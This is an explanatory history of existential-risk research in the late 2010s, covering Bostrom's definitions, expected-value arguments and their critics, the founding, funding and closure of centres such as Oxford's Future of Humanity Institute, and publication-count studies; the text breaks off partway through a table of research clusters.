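# Existential-risk research and its public communication in the late 2010s

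## What existential risk means and why people began to study it

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Scientists had worried about particular events of this kind, above all nuclear war, since the 1940s. In the early 2000s a small group of philosophers and scientists began to study all such events together, and the resulting field is often called existential risk studies. By 2015 it had several research centres, and many of its researchers worked in Britain and the United States. Over the next five years they tried to widen the field and explain it to the press, governments and the public. The subject was awkward to explain because nobody had ever observed the outcome they wanted to prevent, they disagreed about how likely it was, and much of their case for caring about it rested on people who do not exist yet.

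### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central definition. An existential risk, wrote Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, is one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this by sorting risks on two scales. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly the event affects each member of it, and here he separated "endurable" harms, from which the victims can recover or with which they can at least cope, from "terminal" ones, which kill them or cripple their prospects for good. His examples make a small grid:

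| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

Only risks in the bottom right-hand cell count as existential. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside it because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom added that calling such a disaster "endurable" did not mean it was acceptable. He also wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition sets the bar unnecessarily high and demotes historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category.

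Under the second half of the definition, a catastrophe can be existential without killing everybody if the loss is permanent. One of Bostrom's examples is a civilisation whose technology stops developing for ever. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, described existential risks more briefly as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. According to Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued in 2015 that requiring permanence was too strict. They wanted to include cases such as a worldwide totalitarian state that oppresses people for a time and then falls. They proposed to define an existential catastrophe by the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is roughly the value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

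Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. In their edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) used the term for anything with the potential to cause death and destruction on a global scale. In a review of the book, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2009) gave the threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The editors, however, set no exact threshold; they gave that figure as a clear case and 10,000 deaths as a clear non-case. Other researchers require the deaths of a tenth or even a quarter of the world's population, so two papers about "global catastrophic risk" may concern events that differ in size by a factor of 80 or more.

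Existential catastrophes are global catastrophes so severe that humanity could not recover from them, as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Futures*. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people but left governments and farms working would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one. An asteroid several kilometres across might kill everyone, which would be an existential catastrophe.

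Civilisational collapse means the loss of the institutions and systems that sustain complex societies, with some people surviving. A large nuclear war that left a small group of survivors living in stone-age conditions would be a collapse. It would also be an existential catastrophe if their descendants could not rebuild. Nobody knows how likely rebuilding would be, so researchers can agree about the immediate damage from a nuclear war and still disagree about whether to call it an existential risk.

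### Before 2002

The idea that humans might simply die out is much newer than stories about the end of the world. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Moynihan, a historian of ideas, contrasts the two. In religious apocalypses a god ends the world for a reason and conscious life usually continues somewhere else, whereas extinction has no purpose and the rest of the universe continues without us. Naturalists mostly denied that any species could vanish until Georges Cuvier showed that bones dug up in Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Even then, Beard and Torres point out, scientists did not agree until the second half of the twentieth century on anything that could plausibly kill every human, other than the eventual running-down of the universe.

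Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a fear that they and their colleagues soon dismissed. Others worried about what governments would do with the weapon. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes how a group in Chicago helped advance the Franck report of June 1945, which foresaw an arms race and opposed a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. Four months after Hiroshima, the same group published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, later famous for its Doomsday Clock. The founders aimed it at the public because they believed public pressure would make politicians act responsibly.

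In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They feared that radioactive particles would kill a minority suddenly and the majority slowly. The manifesto led in 1957 to the Pugwash Conferences, which helped scientists on both sides of the Cold War communicate and did background work for several arms-control treaties.

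By the early 1980s attention had moved from radioactivity to smoke. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight. Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a similar effect from nuclear war. In this "nuclear winter", soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block the sun, and harvests would fail around the world. Before the journal *Science* published the study, Sagan wrote a cover story for the popular magazine *Parade* in October 1983 to reach the public and politicians first. Beard and Torres report that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending nuclear proliferation. A statesman's compliment is weak evidence of what the campaign achieved, but it shows that the warning reached the Soviet leadership.

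### One class of threat

Each of these campaigns concerned one danger or a few related ones. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which grew out of a talk in Palo Alto the year before, listed nuclear war alongside engineered viruses, asteroid impacts, badly programmed superintelligent machines, self-replicating nanoscale robots and accidents in physics laboratories. He also included the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. Beard and Torres date the unified field from this paper, although Isaac Asimov and the philosopher John Leslie had already published book-length surveys of possible catastrophes, in 1979 and 1996 respectively.

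The newer claim was that these threats, whatever their causes, share features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. Societies learned to deal with fires, shipwrecks and epidemics by trial and error, but nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it. Protection is also a global public good. Everyone benefits no matter who pays, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Many of the people with a stake in the result have also not been born yet.

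Baum gave more practical reasons for studying the risks together. Researchers must compare them to judge which is most pressing, and several come from technologies with large benefits, so they raise similar problems for regulators. He also conceded that such broad work may lose quality. Another drawback was that research on the whole class had typically concentrated on sudden "knock out" events, as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted. Several contributors to their special issue argued that this focus left out slow collapses, in which many smaller stresses add up.

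Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, shaped early work on existential risk. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humans survive but never develop into "posthumans"), "shrieks" (posthumans arise but achieve only a small part of what is possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value). A reader who does not want a posthuman future might agree that a bang is a disaster but question whether a crunch is one.

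Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, began to grow around 2009 and became a main source of the field's recruits and money. Its members at first focused on global poverty. They compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable each was, and some concluded that the far future scored best.

That conclusion rests on longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Many effective altruists also lean toward utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but the conclusion does not require it.

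### The expected-value argument

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a catastrophe had a 1 in 100 chance (an illustrative figure) of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the expected number of deaths would be 8 billion × 0.01, or 80 million. If a project lowered that chance by one in a million, from 0.01 to 0.009999, the expected number of deaths would fall to 79,992,000. The difference is 8,000, so by this reckoning the project is worth as much as one that is certain to save 8,000 lives.

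The starting probability doesn't affect the result, so a cut of one in a million is worth 8,000 lives whether the original risk was 1 in 2 or 1 in 10,000. A researcher could therefore call a catastrophe improbable and still think that preventing it deserved a great deal of money. The argument so far doesn't depend on unusual ethical views. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a chapter of the 2008 book, used ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that society should try much harder to reduce these risks, even on very weak assumptions about the value of humanity's survival.

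Counting the future lives that extinction would prevent makes the result far larger. Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth. One millionth of 500 trillion is 500 million, which is 62,500 times the earlier answer. A sceptic who gives such a future only a 1 in 100 chance still gets 5 million.

Bostrom went much further. He considered a future of 10^54 years of subjective experience, most of it in simulated minds, and gave that estimate a mere 1% chance of being right. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then, he wrote, be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. (That is 10^20 lives. With a century to each life, his inputs actually give 10^30. An error of ten billion times makes no difference to the force of the argument, and some readers may find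 that troubling in itself.)

This argument is open to several objections. One is that preventing a life from starting is not a loss comparable to a death. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", and anyone who agrees would count the 8,000 present lives but not the 500 million future ones. Another objection is that people may not know which actions reduce the risk. The researcher John Halstead, in a paper that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh summarise, asked whether research into geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) would raise or lower existential risk, and found a plausible case for each. If nobody knows whether an action raises or lowers the risk, the number of lives at stake is not a reason to take it.

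The objection that persisted was Pascal's mugging, named after Pascal's wager, the argument that the reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet even if God is unlikely to exist. In the mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises in return to use secret powers to create 10 quadrillion happy lives. You think this is almost certainly a lie, and put the chance that it's true at one in a trillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected 10,000 lives in exchange for your wallet, so you should hand it over. If you lower your probability, the stranger can name a bigger number. You also can't set the probability at zero, at least under the Bayesian approach that many in the field favour. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised as evidence comes in, and a probability that starts at zero can never be revised.

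Most people would refuse to hand over the wallet and conclude that something goes wrong when tiny probabilities are combined with enormous stakes. The same doubt applies to Bostrom's billionth of a billionth. Beard and Torres observe that a critic can take the calculation as a *reductio ad absurdum* of longtermism. The doubt is much weaker for the first version of the argument, which uses 8 billion living people and a risk reduction that somebody might be able to estimate.

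### Improbable or merely unprecedented

Many researchers in the field rejected the comparison with the mugger because they did not think the probabilities were tiny. When Bostrom announced a draft of his paper, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he said that it argued for a "substantial probability" that humanity would fall victim to one of these risks. In the published version he called it misguided to put the figure below 25%, though he thought that even 1% would justify serious attention. (This is only a partial reply. What counts in the calculation is the chance that a given project makes the difference, and that can be minute even when the catastrophe itself is likely.)

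Other descriptions instead emphasised rarity or low probability. Baum began by saying that even a low-probability global catastrophe may be a substantial risk, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of "very rare or even unprecedented developments". Scientists can estimate the frequency of some rare events, such as asteroid strikes. Bostrom cited an estimate of one impact about every half a million years by a body at least a kilometre across. There is no comparable record for an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence, so any probability assigned to either expresses someone's degree of belief. The absence of past cases does not by itself make that probability low.

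The period over which a risk is stated also affects how alarming it sounds. Toby Ord's estimates, which Hear This Idea reproduces, put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and about 1 in 6 from all causes. Spread evenly over the century, 1 in 6 comes to roughly 1 in 550 a year, which sounds remote. These risks are usually described as "low-probability, high-impact", which is fair for asteroids. But researchers still disagreed about whether the probability was low for artificial intelligence or engineered viruses, so using the phrase for those risks meant taking a side.

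## Research centres and their funding: the institutional record

By 2018 a researcher who wanted to study existential or global catastrophic risk could apply to several organisations that existed mainly for that purpose. These seven were the main ones:

| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Base | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | existential risk, artificial intelligence, biosecurity |
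| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | United States | risk analysis across many kinds of catastrophe |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | University of Cambridge | biological, environmental and technological risks |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 2012 | László Szombatfalvy | Stockholm | international governance of global risks |
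| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Boston area | grants and outreach, mostly on artificial intelligence |
| ALLFED (Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters) | 2017 | David Denkenberger and others | United States | food supply after a disaster that ruins harvests |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 | Hilary Greaves (first director) | University of Oxford | philosophy and economics of doing the most good |

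Two more organisations worked on artificial intelligence alone. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of the subject, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

FHI was established in 2005. Its first website went up in October of that year and announced the aim of becoming "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Writers sometimes date the institute to 2003, perhaps because of a loosely worded sentence in which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century?* and FHI "was established", which reads as one date for both events.

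### Oxford

FHI began with money from one donor. James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from the philosopher Julian Savulescu and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift then paid for a few researchers for three years.

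*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, is the fullest account of how it used its funding. Anders Sandberg had worked there since January 2006, and he admits that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, but he is candid about money. In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they often worked on whatever somebody would fund. The European Union paid for their first big project, on the ethics of human enhancement. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together.

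Early publication figures are a poor measure of how much research on existential risk was going on. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and 5 books, a large output for so few people. But Sandberg concedes that the staff may have written a fair amount of this to satisfy grants.

Around 2010 the institute's researchers began to shift their work from enhancement to artificial intelligence. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest of the book. He published the result as *Superintelligence* in 2014. It became a bestseller, and the institute's income rose sharply afterwards.

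FHI used that income to set up a biosecurity team and, in 2017, a programme on the governance of AI under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In 2018 it added doctoral scholarships and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to work on questions they chose themselves. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. The total number who had worked there was much higher, because Bostrom hired on contracts of two or three years and, Sandberg guesses, only about 30% of recruits got an offer to stay on.

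Its staff also spent a good deal of time talking to governments. Sandberg names eight colleagues who gave presentations to the UK Parliament. In October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations about the dangers of future technology. (Ough describes this as briefing a committee and Sandberg as an invitation to address the General Assembly, which sounds a good deal grander.)

### Cambridge

CSER's three founders were the philosopher Price, the astronomer Rees and the software entrepreneur Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype. In an early newspaper feature, *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, Whitehead listed CSER's concerns as synthetic biology, artificial intelligence and threats to the environment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's founding executive director. The two centres therefore shared people from the start,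 and Sandberg calls them "sibling institutes".

The Cambridge centre regularly published reports on its activities for supporters. In the one it wrote in February 2020, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave its goals as understanding existential risk, having an impact on it and building the field. It then listed what it had done over the previous four months:

| What CSER counted | Figure or examples |
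|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 6, on subjects from the ethics of extinction to the decline of Rome |
| Policy reports | 6, including one on its own 2018 conference |
| Contact with decision-makers | Google, DeepMind, Singapore's government, Extinction Rebellion, a UK defence think-tank |
| Public lectures | 3 |
| New staff | 4, with 4 more posts open |
| Website visitors (over two months) | 12,202 |
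| Newsletter subscribers | more than 7,000 |
| Twitter followers | 8,542 |

Nearly everything in this table measures effort or attention. It is easy to check that four researchers spoke at the defence think-tank's conference in December 2019, but much harder to find out whether any official changed a plan as a result. Most research centres report in the same way, and a centre that works on events that have never happened has even less chance of showing results, because it can't point to catastrophes it prevented.

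One line of work did leave a record in Parliament. Three contributors to the *Futures* special issue had recommended a cross-party parliamentary group to represent people not yet born, and they launched one in January 2018. By early 2020 the group had opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy and advised on the drafting of a Future Generations Bill, which campaigners launched in Parliament on 12 February. CSER said the campaign drew on its research. Although launching a bill is much easier than passing one, it is better evidence of influence than a meeting.

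One of the new posts was devoted to communication. Lara Mani, a geoscientist who had designed video games to teach people in the Eastern Caribbean about volcanoes, joined CSER in January 2020 to test which ways of presenting global risk are effective and whether knowing more about a risk leads people to act. By then researchers had been warning the public about existential risk for well over a decade, mostly without such tests.

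### The Cambridge conferences

Sandberg describes field-building as persuading other specialists that a new topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible and then setting up research agendas and organisations. CSER attempted this with the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, first held in 2016 with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and a smaller grant from FLI. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that one of the conference's main purposes was to broaden the research and connect it with other kinds of expertise.

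They saw a gap between established research communities. Scientists already had communities for particular dangers, and others for disaster response, risk analysis and risk communication. A volcanologist, for example, knows which eruptions could affect the whole world, but may never have asked how one would affect trade in food. People who study existential risk in general ask such questions but usually don't know enough volcanology to answer them.

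The conference led to the special issue of *Futures*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced as a collection of fifteen papers, many of them first presented in 2016. Two researchers wrote about ecosystem collapse and two about how Korean cities cope with climate change. Others wrote about chemical weapons, supervolcanoes and the use of criminal law after disasters.

Some contributors disagreed with the priorities of the older centres. A group that worked on ethics for the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme, called speculation about general artificial intelligence "somewhat premature" and said it distracted from the problems of the simpler systems already in use. The conference organisers had therefore reached beyond their usual circle, but the newcomers may not have stayed, since a scholar can contribute once to a special issue and then return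 to a home discipline. Finding out how many stayed would require a count of their later publications.

CSER held a second conference in 2018 and published a report on it. It planned another, titled "2020 Hindsight", for 6 and 7 April 2020, but postponed it because of the pandemic.

### The smaller organisations

GCRI was a think-tank rather than a university department. Baum was one of the few people outside Oxford and Cambridge who published steadily on existential risk. A Swedish financier created the Global Challenges Foundation, which concentrated on how countries might govern global risks together and also commissioned opinion surveys.

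FLI passed donors' money to researchers, brought them together at conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017, and ran publicity campaigns, but it did little research of its own. ALLFED studied a narrower problem than any of the others, which was how to feed people if a nuclear winter or a huge volcanic eruption ruined several years of harvests. Sandberg later joined its board.

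GPI was the most conventionally academic of the seven. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, led it for its first few years and brought together philosophers and economists to work on what they called global priorities research. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt described this work as academic research that helps decision-makers do good more effectively. Existential risk was only part of it, alongside questions such as how to decide when one has almost no idea of the consequences.

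### Where the money came from

The field had little money in its first ten years. According to Sandberg's figures, the Future of Humanity Institute had received £2.5 million from the Oxford Martin School, £0.9 million from Amlin and about £0.76 million from a few private individuals by 2016. That is roughly £4.2 million in total, or about £400,000 a year, excluding some research grants.

Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project became new sources of money in 2015. In January, Musk announced a gift to FLI, reported in the press as $10 million, for research on keeping artificial intelligence beneficial. FLI divided money among applicants, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in the first round. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also announced a £1 million grant from FLI, to be shared with FHI, for a joint centre on the long-term effects of AI and the policies that governments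 might adopt. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project both funded this grant.

Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, later wrote that Musk had donated £1 million in 2015 and called him a benefactor of FHI. This was probably the same £1 million, but Cherwell left out the second donor and the second recipient. FHI's $1.8 million may well include part of it. Anyone who added up the donor's gift, FLI's grants and the centres' announcements would count some of this money two or three times.

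Open Philanthropy soon became the largest funder. It is a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism, most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it now calls itself Coefficient Giving. It also published its grants, so outsiders can follow this money much more closely than any other. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, dates the earliest grants to FHI to September 2016 and March 2017. Together with the sums that Open Philanthropy lists, they begin this series:

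| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | general support | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | work on global catastrophic risks | $12,250,810 |
| February 2020 | doctoral positions | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| 2021 | research scholars programmes | $3,121,861 |

Two smaller grants, $400,000 for administration and $30,000 for a survey of economists, bring the total to about $20.4 million. The 2018 award alone accounts for sixty per cent of this, and more than two-thirds of the rest was for doctoral students and young scholars. Open Philanthropy presented the doctoral money as a continuation of the 2018 award.

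Two different sums are cited for Open Philanthropy's award to the Future of Humanity Institute. The funder's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. The other sum, $12,250,810, is what Open Philanthropy had committed by January 2021, when it last updated the amount. At the exchange rates of the time, that was worth between £9 million and £10 million, or a little over 70% of the maximum.

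The rest of the grant depended on FHI hiring people. Sandberg blames the philosophy faculty, which had few staff to handle recruitment and later stopped it altogether. He says that a large part of the grant remained unspent. The maximum grant was more than three times what FHI had received from its main sources in the previous decade, but the institute never had the full amount to use.

No other centre's grants from Open Philanthropy were nearly as large in the available records. FLI received several between August 2015 and June 2018. The last of these was $250,000 over two years, according to a copy of the grant record on the Longterm Wiki, and Open Philanthropy later gave another $100,000.

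CSER relied on a different funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the investor John Templeton set up. The foundation paid for a pilot project and then for a successor. In *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the foundation's description of the pilot, the researchers promised scientific papers and better practices for reducing risk. They also promised to "greatly expand the community of scholars, technologists, and policymakers" who knew about such risks, so the foundation had explicitly agreed to fund field-building. For the successor, described in the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, they promised academic papers, policy reports, two books and media work for a wider public. Mani's post was part of this second project.

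CSER also had a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, and "matching funds from generous philanthropists and foundations". It announced that the new money would fund its programmes through to 2024, but did not name the philanthropists or give amounts. Such gifts are the hardest part of the field's income to reconstruct. Tallinn, for instance, helped to found two of the seven organisations and gave money to others, but individual donors do not have to publish their gifts. Any ranking of funders will therefore favour those who kept public databases.

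The field had few large donors, and several of them held strong views about which risks mattered most. Critics later argued that this influenced what researchers were willing to say.

### Researchers outside the centres

A history based on these seven organisations would overlook many people who worked on the same dangers. Zia Mian, co-director of Princeton's programme on science and global security, lectured on nuclear disarmament at CSER in 2019. He doesn't appear on any list of existential risk researchers compiled from the centres' staff pages, although nuclear war is one of the oldest risks of this kind.

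Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention older organisations that had broadened their work to cover more kinds of global catastrophe, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Garrick Institute for Risk Sciences. Kyoto University had opened a Global Survivability Institute in 2013, and a group at Freiburg had worked on the law and governance of existential risk since 2016. Teachers at Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Warwick and Harvard had started courses or workshops on existential risk. The UK's chief scientific adviser included a chapter on it in his 2014 annual report, and Finland sponsored a report on it in 2017.

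People without a post are even harder to find in the institutional record. Much early discussion took place on blogs, including *Overcoming Bias*, which FHI helped to start in 2006 and which later gave rise to the forum LessWrong. Many participants had no academic job and applied for no grants. CSER's visitors in 2019 and 2020 included an undergraduate from Nirma University in India whose work modelling how AI develops is on record only because he came to Cambridge.

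The grant databases can make the field look larger than it was. FHI's staff count included people who worked on insurance or the ethics of enhancement, and GPI's publications include papers on animal welfare and on how charities should give. Depending on who counts as an existential-risk researcher, the same documents could support an estimate of a few dozen researchers around 2018 or several hundred.

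### The closure of FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was at its largest in 2020, when Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring staff or raising money. The faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions, but senior researchers left and nobody replaced them. In 2021 the AI governance programme, by then the institute's largest team, left the university and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

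Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His favourite example is a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. Getting the money into FHI's account took 308 emails, and the staff adopted "the Oxford" as a unit of administrative work equal to 308 emails. Ough found a case where the harm was more obvious. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a forecasting project and wanted to extend it to the whole world to warn governments about a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit needed to hire outside programmers, and the extension never happened.

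The university said much less. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after such a review to close the institute. The spokesperson also praised FHI's contribution and predicted that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Neither reason explains the 2020 freeze. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, published on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, pointed out that nobody had made the reasons for the freeze public.

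Most of what outsiders know comes from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with the same short statement. Ough discloses that his magazine also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main donor. The most persuasive evidence is former staff's criticism of their own institute. Sandberg wrote that they had not invested enough in university politics and had made "serious missteps" in dealing with other parts of Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research before relations with the university.

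Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), said that Oxford's philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". By the end of the 2010s FHI was larger than the faculty it belonged to, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty's administration, built for a small humanities department, struggled with this. FHI staff discussed a transfer to the physics department, but it never happened, and they suspected the philosophers of blocking it.

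Some people instead linked the closure to a scandal. In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release a 1996 email in which he had endorsed a racist claim about intelligence, Bostrom published the email himself and apologised for it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the email can't have caused it, but it could have made the faculty less willing to save the institute. Bostrom says the university denied this when he asked, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

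Part of FHI's largest grant was unspent and the faculty had stopped it from raising money, so lack of money was not the problem. The closure also does not show that interest in existential risk had faded. Toby Ord moved to another Oxford institute to work on the governance of AI, and others went to AI companies, think-tanks and government. In spring 2024 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was still working on much the same subjects, and one of its researchers had just won funding from Open Philanthropy.

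### The closure of GPI

Writing about the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Ough noted that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. He called GPI "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to recognise as academic work. GPI also closed, at the end of July 2025, although its earlier survival had seemed to suggest that a centre could last in Oxford if it followed the normal rules.

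The Global Priorities Institute published an online history as it was closing, but did not explain why it was closing. The history listed 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures and a training programme whose graduates had gone on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. The institute expected "a community of interested researchers" to continue the work and invited readers to sign up for news of any successor.

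## The research literature: what publication counts show

Researchers who thought that too few people studied human extinction often compared the number of papers on it with the number on dung beetles. Bostrom (2013) charted how many papers Scopus, a large academic database, listed in August 2012 for "dung beetle", "Star Trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". *Endgame Philosophy* gives the result as 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

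Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* repeated Bostrom's complaint, though its writer found him "a bit high-handed". In 2018 the physician Emilia Javorsky reported in Xconomy's *Why Human Extinction Needs a Marketing Department* that another database, ScienceDirect, had 157 results for "human extinction" and 1,627 for "dung beetle". She blamed the neglect largely on a lack of awareness and urged designers, artists and marketing experts to help.

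### What the beetles prove

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, describes an attempt to check the claim with Google Scholar in February 2019. The writer counted results dated 2018 or later and kept widening the search on the extinction side. Together with the two earlier searches, the results look like this:

| Database and search terms | Dung beetles | Extinction | Beetle papers per extinction paper |
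|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus, 2012: "human extinction" | about 900 | fewer than 50 | more than 18 |
| ScienceDirect, 2018: "human extinction" | 1,627 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Google Scholar, 2019: "human extinction" | 1,830 | 449 | 4.1 |
| The same, plus "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" | 1,830 | 940 | 1.9 |
| The same, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts | 1,830 | 1,180 | 1.6 |

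The writer then excluded entries that Google Scholar listed only because other papers cited them. This cut the count for beetles to 1,080, below the count for extinction. But in a sample of the papers, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the extinction papers were not about the end of humanity. Other search terms also returned irrelevant papers. "Catastrophic risk" without "global" returned papers on insurance against hurricanes and droughts, and "mass extinction" returned papers on natural history.

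Keyword counts measure research on dung beetles much more accurately than research on human extinction. Almost anyone who studies dung beetles will use the phrase, but a scientist can spend a career on nuclear winter or vaccines without writing "human extinction". Bostrom conceded in an endnote that much academic literature dealt with individual existential risks. His narrower claim was that scholars rarely treated extinction or existential risk as a subject in itself, and he gave four examples of work that did. The search results support that claim, but they are poor evidence that society neglected the dangers, because governments and other bodies outside universities also spend money and time on them.

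### Mapping the field by its references

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the field more carefully in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full text. They found 3,437 documents.

Searching for "global catastrophic risk" finds the field's papers fairly reliably, because hardly anyone outside the field uses the phrase. "Existential risk" is much less reliable, because many writers use it for anything very bad, such as a threat to one patient's life or to a single industry. Jehn and colleagues therefore used bibliographic coupling, which measures how similar two papers are by the references they share, to separate these papers from the rest.

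They used a rule called fractional counting, which gives more weight to rarely cited references. Each shared reference adds one divided by the number of times it is cited in the whole dataset. If two papers share one reference with 100 citations and another with 4, the strength of their link is 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26. If both shared references had 100 citations, it would be only 0.02. This makes sense because papers on very different subjects may both cite Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but two papers that both cite an obscure study of edible leaves are probably about the same subject.

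A program then sorted the documents into clusters with strong links inside them. Roughly half of the documents had no connection to the main network, and the researchers set these aside, along with very small clusters and documents that shared only one reference with all the others. Next, the nine authors read the titles and abstracts in each remaining cluster. They dropped eight clusters that most of them considered irrelevant and three more that contained very few relevant documents. They were left with 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

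| Cluster | Examples of its subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | definitions, classifications, duties to future generations |
| Artificial intelligence | loss of control, arms races, the moral status of digital minds |
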